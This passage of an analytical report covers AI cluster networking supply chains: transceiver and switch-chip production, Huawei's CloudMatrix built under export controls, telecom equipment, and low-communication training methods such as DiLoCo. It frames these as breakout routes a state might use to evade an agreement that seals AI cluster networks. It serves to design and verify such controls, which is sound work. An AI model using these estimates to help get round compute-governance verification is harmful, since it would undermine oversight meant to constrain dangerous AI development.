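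Existing contracts would keep some factories busy for a while even after a complete stop. Lumentum has three-year contracts for pump lasers, which power the amplifiers in long-distance fibre links, and most of these require customers to pay even if they don't take the goods, according to Statementdog's *Lumentum Holdings Inc. (LITE) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Similar contracts for transceiver lasers would leave cloud companies with parts they no longer needed. But a government ban might release the cloud companies from such contracts, and the makers would then lose the income.

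Unused stock could be large. In 2023, Cisco's customers had accumulated more than a month's worth of uninstalled equipment. TrendForce's forecast for 2026 works out to more than five million modules a month, enough for 13 of the 800G example networks. Inspectors would therefore have to search warehouses as well as clusters in use.

### Idle factories and an earlier slump

The supply freed by a halt would not last indefinitely, since makers without orders close production lines and lay off staff. This happened after telephone and internet companies built too much fibre capacity in the late 1990s. JDS Uniphase, then one of the largest makers of optical components, had about 29,000 employees in early 2001 and fewer than 10,000 by 2003. Its annual revenue fell from $3.2 billion to under $700 million over two years.

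Even after a slump of that size, production would be large compared with the needs of one cluster. If output of 800G and faster modules fell 80% below the 2026 forecast, factories would still make about 34,500 a day, and the 400,000 modules in the 800G example would equal about 12 days of world output. A halt on AI would be unlikely to end production altogether, because ordinary cloud services also use fast transceivers and would need to replace broken ones. However, the remaining production lines might be in the wrong country or make the wrong models.

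The worst case for a state would be a long halt during which makers stopped producing a particular chip and sold their stock. A new order for an advanced switch chip or signal processor would then take the full half-year of production, or longer if engineers had to restore a discontinued process or find new suppliers. Lasers could take a similar time, and customers would have to test the new modules before relying on them. A state could avoid much of this delay by keeping a small production line running for its ordinary data centres.

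Makers that survive a slump can recover quickly. Applied Optoelectronics lost half of its annual revenue between 2017 and 2019 as large data centre customers cut their orders, but it kept making lasers and could expand when demand returned. Lumentum's quarterly revenue was below $350 million in late 2024, after a slump in orders from telecom and cloud customers, and reached $1.26 billion two years later, partly because of higher prices. Lumentum still had its factories and many experienced staff, so a maker that had shut down completely would take longer to recover.

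The best time to buy replacements would therefore probably be the first months of a halt on building, when production lines were idle but still staffed and warehouses were full. Several years later, a state might face no queue but also find fewer factories making what it needed.

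## Huawei's cluster network, built under export controls

A state that cannot buy network equipment has to build its own, as Huawei, China's largest maker of telecom equipment, has done since the United States began to cut off its suppliers in 2019. By 2025 the company was selling CloudMatrix 384, a system that connects 384 Huawei accelerators through Huawei switches and thousands of ordinary optical modules. Huawei's record gives some idea of how long it takes to build substitutes, though the company has relied on foreign chip factories more than its reputation for self-sufficiency suggests.

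### What Huawei lost in 2019 and 2020

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to sell to it. Huawei said that by October it was mass-producing 5G base stations without American parts. It managed this so quickly because it already designed many of its own chips, and suppliers in Taiwan, Japan and Europe could still sell to it. It also stockpiled, and its inventories were worth about 167 billion yuan ($24 billion) at the end of 2019, 73% more than a year earlier.

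The 2020 rules did more damage. In May, Washington began requiring licences for foreign factories that used American equipment to make Huawei-designed chips, and in August it extended the rule to most chips Huawei bought from other designers. TSMC, which made Huawei's best chips, stopped deliveries in mid-September. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 30% in 2021, partly because it ran short of phone chips and had sold its budget phone brand.

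Huawei did not release a phone with an advanced new processor of its own until August 2023. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC made that processor with a 7-nanometre process, a generation behind the 5-nanometre process TSMC had used for Huawei in 2020. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, said in early 2023 that the company had replaced 13,000 components and redesigned 4,000 circuit boards in three years.

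Switching to other suppliers therefore took Huawei months, while replacing its chip manufacturer took about three years. SMIC was already a large company in 2020, and it made the new processor on foreign machines.

### Inside CloudMatrix 384

Zuo, Lin and colleagues describe the system for Huawei in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Each server contains eight Ascend 910 accelerators, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips. The 48 servers fill 12 racks, and four more racks hold a second layer of switches. The scale-up network, called Unified Bus, connects every accelerator to every other at full capacity. It is a two-layer fat tree in seven planes, much like the multi-plane networks described earlier. Each plane has 16 second-layer chips with 48 ports each, which makes 5,376 ports across the seven planes. A separate scale-out network joins several CloudMatrix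 systems over standard RoCE, and a third network handles storage and management.

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (2025), an independent analysis by Patel, Nishball and Xie, counts 6,912 400G optical modules in each system. The layout in Huawei's paper supports this number. Each accelerator has 14 links to the scale-up network. If one module carries two links, each accelerator needs seven modules at its own end and seven at the far end, so the scale-up network needs 5,376 in total, which is also the figure besthub.dev gives. The other 1,536 modules amount to four per accelerator, which is what a two-layer scale-out network with one 400G connection per accelerator requires. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* retells the same analysis but calls them 800G modules, probably by mistake.

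Seven 400G modules give each accelerator about 350 gigabytes per second in each direction, compared with 450 for an H100's NVLink. Huawei's network comes close to the speed of Nvidia's older one and connects far more accelerators. Zuo and colleagues report that communicating between servers, rather than within one, reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of delay.

Huawei's performance tests used DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Each accelerator processed 6,688 input tokens per second. It generated 1,943 tokens per second when each user could wait up to 50 milliseconds per token, and 538 when the limit was 15 milliseconds. For comparison, Huawei cites an average of 1,850 generated tokens per second for each Nvidia H800 that DeepSeek used. These are Huawei's measurements of its own product, and they concern inference. The small loss of bandwidth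 between servers is better evidence that the network would also work for training.

Inspectors could disable much of this network by removing the four switch racks, which would leave 48 separate servers with eight accelerators each. But inference would also slow down, since Huawei's fastest method spreads one model over as many as 160 accelerators.

### Why ordinary modules could replace copper

Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 accelerators in one rack over copper cables, which work only over a metre or two at these speeds. Patel and colleagues estimate that an Ascend 910C, the version in CloudMatrix, has a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell accelerator, so Huawei needed about five times as many to build a faster system. That many accelerators do not fit in one rack, and optical links were the practical way to connect the 16 racks.

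Huawei could use ordinary modules because a transceiver does not need to interpret the data it carries. The accelerators and switch chips at either end handle the proprietary protocol, so Huawei had to design its own switch chips but could buy the kind of optics that many Chinese companies make.

In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar system of 256 H100s with optical links between racks, but never put it into production. According to Patel and colleagues, the transceivers and the second layer of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei accepted these drawbacks because it could not buy better accelerators.

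At the two prices used above for 400G modules, $200 and $719, the optics for one system would cost between $1.4 million and $5 million. Press reports in 2025 put the price of the whole system at about $8 million, so Huawei must have paid near the lower end for its modules. Failures add to the cost. If each pair of modules in the scale-up network failed once in five years, as in the earlier example, a system would have a failure about every 16 hours.

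Patel and colleagues estimate that the system has nearly twice the computing power of an NVL72 but draws 4.1 times as much electrical power, or roughly half a megawatt. Each calculation therefore takes about 2.5 times as much energy. Much of the difference probably comes from the older accelerators rather than the optics. Patel and colleagues argue that the extra energy use matters little because China has enough electricity.

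Building a cluster of 100,000 accelerators this way would take about 260 systems and 1.8 million modules, 1.4 million of them for the scale-up networks. Under a separation agreement that left scale-up networks in place, those 1.4 million modules would stay in the data centre. Operators could use some of them to rebuild the scale-out network, though this would slow the links inside each system. Inspectors would have to count these modules as well as the ones in storage.

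### Transceivers without signal processors

CloudMatrix uses linear modules, which have no digital signal processor (DSP), only simple analogue circuits that drive the laser and amplify the received signal. The switch or accelerator chips at the two ends must correct all the distortion along the path, including distortion from the optics.

Leaving out the DSP reduces each link's power use, cost and delay. The Chinese vendor GIGALIGHT sells a module that keeps signal processing on only some channels. In *2026 AI&DC互连设计新希望* (2026), the company says this cuts power by 30–34% and roughly halves link delay. A fully linear module, which has no DSP, should save more.

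Linear modules, however, work best over short distances and with carefully designed circuit boards, and an operator has to test each module with the chips at both ends. Because the modules have no DSP to restore the signal, combining parts from different makers is more likely to cause errors. The difficulty grows at 200 gigabits per lane. Huawei had an advantage because it designed the accelerators, switch chips and boards.

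Linear modules weaken the strongest American threat against China's transceiver makers. Factories that ran out of American DSPs could make these modules instead, wherever the rest of the network could accept them. A cluster of Nvidia H100s would be a harder case, because its network cards may not correct the signal well enough. China would still need the analogue driver and amplifier chips, some of which come from abroad.

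### Larger systems in 2026

Huawei had installed more than 750 CloudMatrix systems by July 2026, according to 陶's *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) put deployments of Ascend 910C systems at more than 1,000 in September.

If all of these were full systems of 384, they contained about 6.9 million 400G modules, an average of around 400,000 a month since Huawei presented the system in April 2025. The 400G network for 100,000 accelerators needs the equivalent of 600,000 such modules, counting each 800G module as two. That is about six weeks of supply at that rate. The real rate may have been lower, because some systems may be smaller versions and Huawei probably built up a stock before the launch. At $200 each, 6.9 million modules would cost $1.4 billion, well above what Innolight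 would have sold in China over the same period at its early 2026 rate. Other Chinese makers, perhaps including Huawei itself, must therefore have supplied a large share.

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can join up to 8,192 accelerators. Huawei first showed it publicly at a Shanghai conference in July, as Li (2026) reported in *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC*. The machine on display had 1,024 accelerators in 16 racks, with electrical links inside each rack and optical links between racks, according to 陶. This layout needs fewer transceivers per accelerator than CloudMatrix, which uses optics even between servers in the same rack.

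TechNode reported in September that systems with the new Ascend 950 had entered commercial use. Huawei's cloud division began renting Ascend 950 clusters to overseas customers on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). But a rental service could run on much smaller machines than the full 8,192-chip system, and the public evidence for a working system of that size is weak.

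The Ascend 960 should follow in 2027. TechNode describes a system of 4,096 accelerators, whereas *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD* (Jin, 2026) describes one with 15,488 in 220 racks. The larger figure matches a plan Huawei announced in 2025, so the two sources may describe different versions of the product.

The smaller version replaces plug-in transceivers with near-packaged optics, which sit on the circuit board close to the switch or accelerator chip. Huawei says 5,500 of its optical units do the work of 40,000 800G modules and save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 14 watts per module replaced. Operators of such a system could no longer order replacement optics from dozens of vendors. Sealing these units might cause a long delay for a foreign owner, but Beijing could order more from Huawei.

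### Chinese switch chips

China makes most of the switches it uses, but many contain American chips. In September, Reuters' *China surveys Broadcom switch use in state data centers, FT reports* (2026) described a government survey of state-controlled data centres. The survey found that Broadcom might account for up to 90% of their switches. Reuters could not verify the FT's report, and the figure presumably counts Chinese-made switches with Broadcom chips. The authorities were considering telling state data centres to use fewer Broadcom switches.

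Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecom company, design switch chips for their own equipment. Centec, based in Suzhou, sells chips to other switch makers. In *以太网交换芯片国产替代先锋，Scaleup超节点需求正在爆发* (2026), the analyst 张 lists Centec's fastest products at 12.8 and 25.6 terabits per second. Broadcom released a 102.4-terabit chip in June 2025, which puts Centec two generations behind, or about four years at one generation every two years. China Galaxy Securities' *交换芯片国产替代加速* (2026) reports that Chinese switch chips are still on a 7-nanometre process, while Broadcom's are on a 3-nanometre process.

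A finished chip also takes time to reach customers' products. Centec told investors in November that the two chips had entered mass-production use after customers had spent more than a year designing products around them, according to 东方财富网's *盛科通信：12.8T/25.6T产品已在客户处进入量产应用阶段* (2026). 中财网's *盛科通信-U 高端交换芯片放量 毛利率回升迎盈利拐点* (2026) reports that Centec is still developing and verifying a 51.2-terabit chip, and analysts expect its next high-end product to reach mass production in 2027 or later. Centec's November share prospectus budgets 3.31 billion yuan (about $490 million) for the next generation, roughly twice its current annual revenue.

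Buyers have found ways around the lack of faster chips. In March 2026 Alibaba presented a 102.4-terabit switch that contains four Chinese 25.6-terabit chips, each serving a separate plane. The same month, domestic designs won 73.2% of the volume in a tender for RoCE switches held by the state-owned operator China Mobile. Some of the winning models were 51.2-terabit switches. Centec had no 51.2-terabit chip, so the makers of these switches probably used chips from Huawei or ZTE, or combined several smaller ones.

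The fat-tree formulas show what slower chips would mean for the example of 100,000 accelerators with 400G each.

| Switch chip | Network | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51.2 terabits | Three layers, full capacity | 3,906 |
| 25.6 terabits | Two planes of three layers, full capacity | 7,812 |
| 25.6 terabits | Four layers, full capacity | 10,938 |
| 25.6 terabits | Three layers, quarter capacity above the leaves | 3,125 |
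| 12.8 terabits | Four layers, full capacity | 21,875 |

A four-layer network would also need 100,000 more 800G modules than the three-layer one. China could therefore connect this cluster with chips that Centec already sells, if it accepted a larger network or reduced capacity. The disadvantage is greater with 800G accelerators. Four planes built from 25.6-terabit chips would need 15,625 of them in three layers, compared with 2,344 of Broadcom's newest chips.

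Huawei's own production of switch chips is larger than any of these numbers. A CloudMatrix system has 448 switch chips, 336 in the servers and 112 in the switch racks, so 1,000 systems would contain 448,000. But each second-layer chip carries only about 10 terabits per second. The chips are also built for Unified Bus, so they could not simply replace Ethernet switches in another company's cluster.

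### Chip factories, lasers and signal processors

Patel and colleagues found that Huawei's accelerators depended heavily on foreign factories in 2025. TSMC had made the great majority of the Ascend 910B and 910C chips, although American rules barred it from supplying Huawei. Huawei got around the rules by buying about $500 million worth of wafers through another company, Sophgo. The wafers yielded 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into finished chips. Huawei had also stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, mostly from Samsung, before export bans took effect.

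An Ascend 910C contains two dies and eight memory stacks, so the 1,000 systems deployed by September 2026 would have needed 768,000 dies and 3.1 million stacks, well within what Huawei had obtained from abroad. SMIC certainly made some of the dies, but the number of CloudMatrix systems is better evidence that a state can build a large reserve of foreign chips despite export controls than that China could have produced the chips alone.

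Switch chips would be a much smaller burden for SMIC. Patel and colleagues expected it to have capacity for nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025. If each wafer yielded 30 working switch chips, a cautious guess for a large chip, even the 10,938 chips in the table would need fewer than 400 wafers, or several hours of that capacity. The wafers would still take months to process. A design made for TSMC would also need extensive changes before SMIC could produce it. 张 lists delays in moving Centec's chips to Chinese factories as a risk for investors.

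There is less public evidence on lasers. By 2025, Chinese companies such as Yuanjie were selling large volumes of the steady lasers used in silicon photonics, but they were much weaker in fast EMLs, especially at 200 gigabits per lane. A 400G module can use lanes of 100 gigabits or less, so China could probably equip an older cluster with its own lasers more easily than a new one.

Fast DSPs are the clearest gap. Huawei designs signal processors for its long-distance equipment, and several Chinese start-ups have worked on versions for data centres. But Innolight still relied mainly on overseas suppliers in mid-2026, despite having strong reasons to find Chinese ones.

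### How long a new industry would take

A state that had accelerators but none of this industry would need much longer than Huawei did. Zuo and colleagues write that designing and deploying a system like CloudMatrix usually takes several years, and Huawei started with thousands of chip designers and a business in switches and optical equipment. The rough estimates below assume generous funding and combine the Chinese record with the times given earlier for new laser lines and chip production.

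| Task | Time for a newcomer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling transceivers from imported parts | 1–2 years | Hiring, alignment equipment and testing |
| Designing a switch chip and having a foreign factory make it | 3–5 years | Design, half a year of production, then over a year to build switches around it |
| Making fast lasers in volume | 4–6 years | About two years for a new line even at an experienced maker |
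| Making advanced chips at home | Over 10 years | SMIC, founded in 2000, took about two decades to reach 7 nanometres with foreign machines |

Such a state might have a domestic network in about five years if foreign factories were willing to make its chips. But suppliers willing to do that would probably also sell it finished switches, and buying those would be much faster. Without foreign factories, it would need well over a decade. Building from nothing is not a realistic way to break out of an agreement, so the state would have to look for existing equipment.

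China's position is different because it already makes a usable version of almost every part. In late 2026 it still could not mass-produce fast DSPs, 200-gigabit EMLs or switch chips to match Broadcom's 102.4-terabit model, and its supply of 51.2-terabit switches was limited. Losing access to these parts would hurt most in a cluster of the newest accelerators, which need 800G connections. For 400G accelerators, 25.6-terabit switch chips and linear modules would be enough if the chips were already in production and the accelerators' network connections could work without DSPs.

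## Telecom equipment and training over slower links

A government that could not get new data centre switches in time might turn to equipment it already has. Telephone and internet carriers own fast routers and optical modules, and ordinary data centres and second-hand dealers hold older 100G gear. This equipment could not quickly reproduce the full-speed network in the 400G example, which uses 350,000 modules. But some training methods work over much slower links, so a state may not need a network as fast as the one under seal.

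### Equipment built for long distances

Long-distance networks use coherent optics, which encode data in the phase of the laser light as well as its brightness and send separate signals in two polarisations. The receiver mixes the incoming light with light from its own laser, and a signal processor corrects the distortion from the fibre. Common 400G coherent modules reach about 120 kilometres with amplifiers, and others reach more than 1,000 kilometres. The modules in the parts lists above reach between 50 metres and 2 kilometres. Each laser can use a slightly different wavelength, so about 60 coherent modules can share a pair of fibres and together carry roughly 25 terabits per second.

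A coherent module typically costs several times as much as a short-range one and draws about twice the power. Many newer coherent modules fit into the same switches as data centre modules, so a state could use them across a hall if both ends of each link are coherent. Older coherent equipment comes in separate boxes, which connect to a router through ordinary short-range modules.

Carrier routers store routes to every network on the internet and can hold gigabytes of packets in memory during congestion. The large Arista switches in Meta's Ethernet cluster are similar machines. A chassis with eight 36-port cards has 288 ports at 400G, or 1,152 at 100G if each port splits into four. A typical 400G data centre switch has only 128 ports, but it is much smaller and costs less per port.

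AI companies already buy long-distance equipment to train across several data centres. Fierce Network's *Optical transmission vendors predict high demand for 400G, 800G in 2026* quotes a Nokia manager who calls 400G mainstream and expects 800G to grow quickly because of clusters that span data centres. *AI boom reshapes optical networking as hyperscaler spending accelerates* (Tomás, 2026) reports that spending on optical equipment between data centres rose 40% in 2025 and that analysts expected another 40% rise in 2026. The drafters of a separation agreement would have to decide whether to seal this equipment too, since some of it connects accelerators, as the switches in the data hall do.

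### Long waits for new equipment

New telecom equipment is no easier to get than data centre equipment. RETN, an international network operator, published a white paper called "AI, Connected" on 9 November 2026. EconoTimes' *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (2026) reports that orders that once took about three months now generally take 12 to 15 months, and some take 18 or longer. Prices have risen by about 50% since the start of 2026. RETN attributes this to competition from AI data centres for chips and other components.

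The company also expects a fibre shortage until at least 2028, and thinks average spot prices in 2026 could be from 2.8 to more than five times the 2025 average. A state rebuilding a cluster in the same hall could avoid this cost by reusing the fibre already there, but a state connecting several sites would need to find unused fibre or take over a carrier's fibre.

RETN sells network connections and benefits if customers order early, but Dell'Oro also reported growing backlogs and lead times in May, according to Converge Digest's *Dell’Oro* (2026). Carriers caused some of the rush themselves. RETN admits that some operators had postponed upgrades to save money and now have to make them when supply is tightest, according to IT之家's *AI热潮推高光网络设备价格，有运营商等交付最久得等一年半* (2026).

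As with transceivers, these waits apply to ordinary customers, and a government could put its own order first. But a state using telecom equipment as a stopgap would probably take it from working networks instead of ordering more.

### What carriers have installed

Carriers rarely publish port counts, so sales are used here as a rough guide. Dell'Oro expected the optical transport market to grow by 16% in 2026 and pass $18 billion, which implies sales of nearly $16 billion in 2025. If sales averaged $15 billion a year and buyers keep equipment for seven years, about $100 billion worth is installed worldwide, at purchase prices. That total includes amplifiers and other parts that would be useless inside a cluster, as well as some equipment owned by cloud companies, but it excludes most routers.

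A carrier could not give up much of this without disrupting its service. In a survey of 77 executives at network operators, only 16% called their networks "very ready" for the AI traffic they expected, according to TelecomTV's *Are telco data transport networks ready for AI?* Ciena, which sells optical equipment, commissioned the survey, and the question was about future growth, so the result is weak evidence of how many routers a government could take in an emergency.

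Second-hand equipment would cause less disruption. The trade journal SCTE Broadband (2026) recommends refurbished hardware from closed data centres and telephone exchanges for adding capacity when new equipment is late. However, the shortage also reduces the supply of used hardware. Comtek's *Optical Network Hardware Market*, a page from a British vendor, describes operators struggling to find replacement parts and keeping ageing equipment running for longer, so less of it reaches dealers.

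### How much data the pods exchange

Whether such equipment is good enough depends on how often the pods exchange updates. In the Llama example from Scher and Thiergart, a pod of 128 H100s sends 812 gigabytes of gradients after every 6.2-second training step and receives the same amount. That is 131 gigabytes per second in each direction, which would fill just over ten 100G links. If the updates were compressed 100-fold and sent 100 times less often, the average rate would fall to 13.1 megabytes per second, about a thousandth of one link's capacity.

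A state could also exchange data less often without compressing it. A 100G link carries 12.5 gigabytes per second, so sending 812 gigabytes takes about 65 seconds. If the pod stopped for this exchange after every step, training would take 11.5 times as long. If it stopped after every 100 steps, which take 620 seconds to calculate, the exchange would add about 10% to the training time.

The table gives the total training time for other links as a multiple of the time with an unlimited network, assuming the accelerators sit idle during each exchange.

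| Link per pod | Time to send 812 gigabytes | Exchange every step | Every 100 steps | Every 100 steps, compressed 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1G | 108 minutes | 1,049 | 11.5 | 1.10 |
| 10G | 11 minutes | 106 | 2.05 | 1.01 |
| 100G | 65 seconds | 11.5 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 400G | 16 seconds | 3.6 | 1.03 | 1.00 |

These figures also depend on a central server averaging the gradients and starting to return results before all the gradients have arrived. Many clusters instead pass the data around a ring of machines, which roughly doubles the amount each pod sends. With a ring, the 10% figure for a 100G link would become 21%.

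### How low-communication training works

Most methods for making exchanges rarer build on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes the basic procedure. Each of M pods starts from the same parameters θ and trains alone on its own data for H steps. The pods then calculate their average change:

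Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

Here θ_old is the shared starting point and θ_m is the parameters that pod m has reached. A second, "outer" optimiser treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update the shared model, which all pods copy before the next round. The outer optimiser has momentum, meaning it carries over part of its previous updates, and this works much better than simply averaging the pods' parameters.

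DiLoCo divides total traffic by H, but each round's data still moves all at once at the end of the round. A variant called Streaming DiLoCo splits the model into fragments and sends them at different times while the accelerators keep calculating. In the Llama example with H = 100, this would spread the 812 gigabytes over 620 seconds. The pod would hardly ever wait, and it would need only about 10.5 gigabits per second, which would leave a single 100G link almost 90% idle.

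In the July 2026 experiments in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on two servers with two A100 accelerators each, connected by a single 100G Ethernet link. Ordinary training sent more than 10 terabytes between the servers, at about 2 gigabytes per second. With DiLoCo exchanging data every 500 steps, the total fell to about 100 gigabytes, sent in occasional bursts.

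The test confirms the reduction in traffic but provides little evidence of the resulting model's quality. The gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model occupy 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so 100 gigabytes covers only a few exchanges. The test also used only four accelerators on two servers, which the researchers acknowledge is far from a real cluster.

### Effects on the quality of the model

Between exchanges, the pods' copies of the model drift apart, which can make the final model worse. Researchers usually measure this effect by the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) found almost no difference for a model with a billion parameters, with a loss of 2.49 for ordinary training and 2.48 for Streaming DiLoCo with an exchange every 30 steps. Exchanging every 100 steps gave slightly worse results in small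 models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew to 4 billion parameters.

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) found the same trend. With four copies, DiLoCo's loss was 2% higher than ordinary training's at 35 million parameters but only 0.26% higher at 2.4 billion. With two copies, DiLoCo did better than ordinary training above several billion parameters, which the researchers confirmed with models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, so the penalty from using a few copies might be negligible.

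Very slow links do more harm because they force a trade-off between model quality and accelerator use. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on eight A100s over connections of 100 to 200 megabits per second. Exchanging updates at every step produced the best model, with a perplexity (another measure of prediction error) of 17.53, but the accelerators were calculating only 1% of the time. A looser method, in which workers averaged with only some of the others, raised this to 49% or more but worsened the perplexity to 19.37. Other variants kept the accelerators busy 45–82% of the time with a smaller loss of quality. A state with 100G links would have hundreds of times as much bandwidth and could avoid most of this trade-off.

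### The largest runs so far

The biggest published training run over ordinary internet connections produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training it on 1.1 trillion tokens. Each round combined updates from up to 20 groups of at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. Each group calculated for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the accelerators were busy about 94.5% of the time. An earlier run, INTELLECT-1, reached 82.1% with a 10-billion-parameter model, even though it exchanged updates only every 100 steps.

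The improvement came from compressing the updates. In every block of 4,096 values, the method keeps the 64 largest and sends each as a 2-bit number with a 12-bit position. The sender adds most of what it left out to its next update, so that information arrives late instead of being lost. An update for the whole model shrinks from 288 gigabytes to about 2 gigabytes, a factor of 146.

Lidin and colleagues report speed limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. If these limits applied to a whole group, downloading 2 gigabytes from each of 16 others would take over eight minutes, which doesn't fit the 70 seconds. The limits may have applied to each accelerator instead, giving each group about 4 gigabits per second. Even then, a 100G link would be 25 times faster.

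The Covenant-72B run helps check the 10,000-fold saving in data sent that Scher and Thiergart assumed. They multiplied two factors of 100 from separate experiments, one of them on fine-tuning, and called the adjustment a large source of error. Covenant-72B compressed its updates 73-fold relative to 16-bit gradients, the baseline in their example, and sent them 30 times less often, for a total saving of about 2,200-fold.

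The resulting model is roughly as good as two older models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres. The table compares their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short passage.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Trained over | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Internet | 67.1 | 80.6 |
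| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | Data centre | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Data centre | 65.6 | 84.3 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Internet | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Internet | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | Data centre | 41.7 | 76.2 |

The models also differ in their data and training recipes, so this is not a controlled comparison. After further training for conversation, Covenant-72B did better than K2 on competition mathematics problems but much worse on school mathematics, scoring 63.9% against K2's 79%. The two earlier models trained over the internet scored poorly for their size. Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU, though its score comes from the first part of an unfinished project. Low-communication training can evidently go wrong, so a state would want to try it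 at a smaller scale before committing a whole cluster.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across its own sites in four American regions, using faster links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The model matched one trained at a single site, and training it took 236 times less bandwidth.

All these runs are small by frontier standards. Training Covenant-72B took roughly 5 × 10^23 operations, at about six operations per parameter for each token. That is about half the 10^24 ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement and 1/200 of a run of 10^26 operations. An average of 24 groups were active at a time, or about 195 accelerators if each group had eight.

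### Fast links inside each pod

Everything above assumes that the accelerators within each pod can still exchange data quickly. *Agora* (2026) explains that accelerators sharing one copy of a model advance in lockstep, so a single slow device holds up the rest. Low-communication methods reduce the need for fast links between pods but not inside them. For example, *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four servers joined by 13-gigabit Ethernet, but the eight accelerators inside each server were connected by NVLink.

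The size of a pod therefore limits the size of the model. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state. The upper limits below exclude memory for intermediate values.

| Pod | Memory | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| One server with 8 H100s | 640 gigabytes | 40 billion parameters |
| One server with 8 B200s | 1.5 terabytes | About 90 billion |
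| 16 servers with 128 H100s | 10.2 terabytes | 640 billion |
| One rack with 72 GB200s | About 13 terabytes | About 800 billion |

Separation would therefore affect states differently depending on their hardware. States with 72-accelerator racks would keep pods that could each hold a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, unless inspectors also removed the NVLink switches. States with H100 servers would have pods of only eight accelerators, and would have to connect servers into bigger pods before training a large model.

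The links between accelerators in the same server have to be fast, as an estimate based on Llama 3.1 405B shows. Meta split each layer across the eight accelerators of a server and spread the layers over 16 servers. Each accelerator then has to send about 240 gigabytes per step to the others in its server. NVLink does this in about half a second, whereas a 100G link for each accelerator would take 19 seconds, three times as long as the whole step. Distance would add further delay, because the eight accelerators exchange data about four times per layer. Over 126 layers, a delay of 20 milliseconds per exchange, roughly that of 4,000 kilometres of fibre, would add about 10 seconds for every batch that passed through the model.

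The links between the 16 servers carry much less. Each server only has to pass each token's intermediate values to the next server, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. By the same estimate, this takes about 11 gigabits per second in each direction with the simplest schedule. Schedules that keep the accelerators busier pass each token through the servers several times, which could raise the traffic to about 90 gigabits per second. One 100G link per server could carry that with little room to spare.

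Small-scale experiments support the idea. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) reviews a method called SWARM, which trained a billion-parameter model this way on old T4 accelerators and lost about 20% of its throughput. The links ran at 500 megabits per second according to Scher and Thiergart, although the review gives the figure in megabytes. The review also mentions a public training run for a model with 7.5 billion parameters. Pipelines should suit larger models better, because the computation in each layer grows faster than the data passed to the next.

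### Connecting 100,000 accelerators with 100G equipment

If the example cluster had complete pods of 128, it would have 782 pods. A single large carrier router with 1,152 ports could connect them all, using one 100G link per pod. The state would need fewer than 2,000 100G modules, and exchanges every 100 steps would add 10–21% to the training time. The state could use cheap short-range modules in the hall and would need coherent modules only between sites.

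A cluster of H100 servers would need more, because the state would also have to rebuild the connections inside each pod. Giving each of the 12,500 servers one 100G link would take 75,000 modules and 488 older switches, each with 128 100G ports, arranged in three layers. With newer switches whose ports can be split into 512 100G ports, 74 switches in two layers and 50,000 modules would be enough. Both options need far less equipment than the full network, which has 3,906 switches and 350,000 modules, and a large country probably has this much 100G equipment in ordinary data centres. But new 100G switches were hard to buy in the summer of 2026.

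These links would also speed up the exchange between pods. Each server holds a sixteenth of the model, so it would send about 51 gigabytes, which would take 4 seconds, or 8 with the ring method. Exchanging every ten steps would add only 7–13% to training time if the links were otherwise free. When pipeline traffic was heavy, engineers would have to exchange less often or accept a longer delay.

At the speeds given earlier, the front-end network provides 200 to 400 gigabits per second for each H100 server. If an agreement left this network in place, the state would already have more bandwidth than the 100G design needs.

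The exchange can also work with a mixture of equipment. Groups in the Covenant-72B run exchanged updates through a commercial storage service, without RDMA or specially tuned switches. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo lets each pod run at its own speed. A central program collects updates from a minimum number of pods, waits briefly for late updates and gives more weight to pods that have processed more data. A pod on a slow or faulty link can therefore fall behind without stopping the others.

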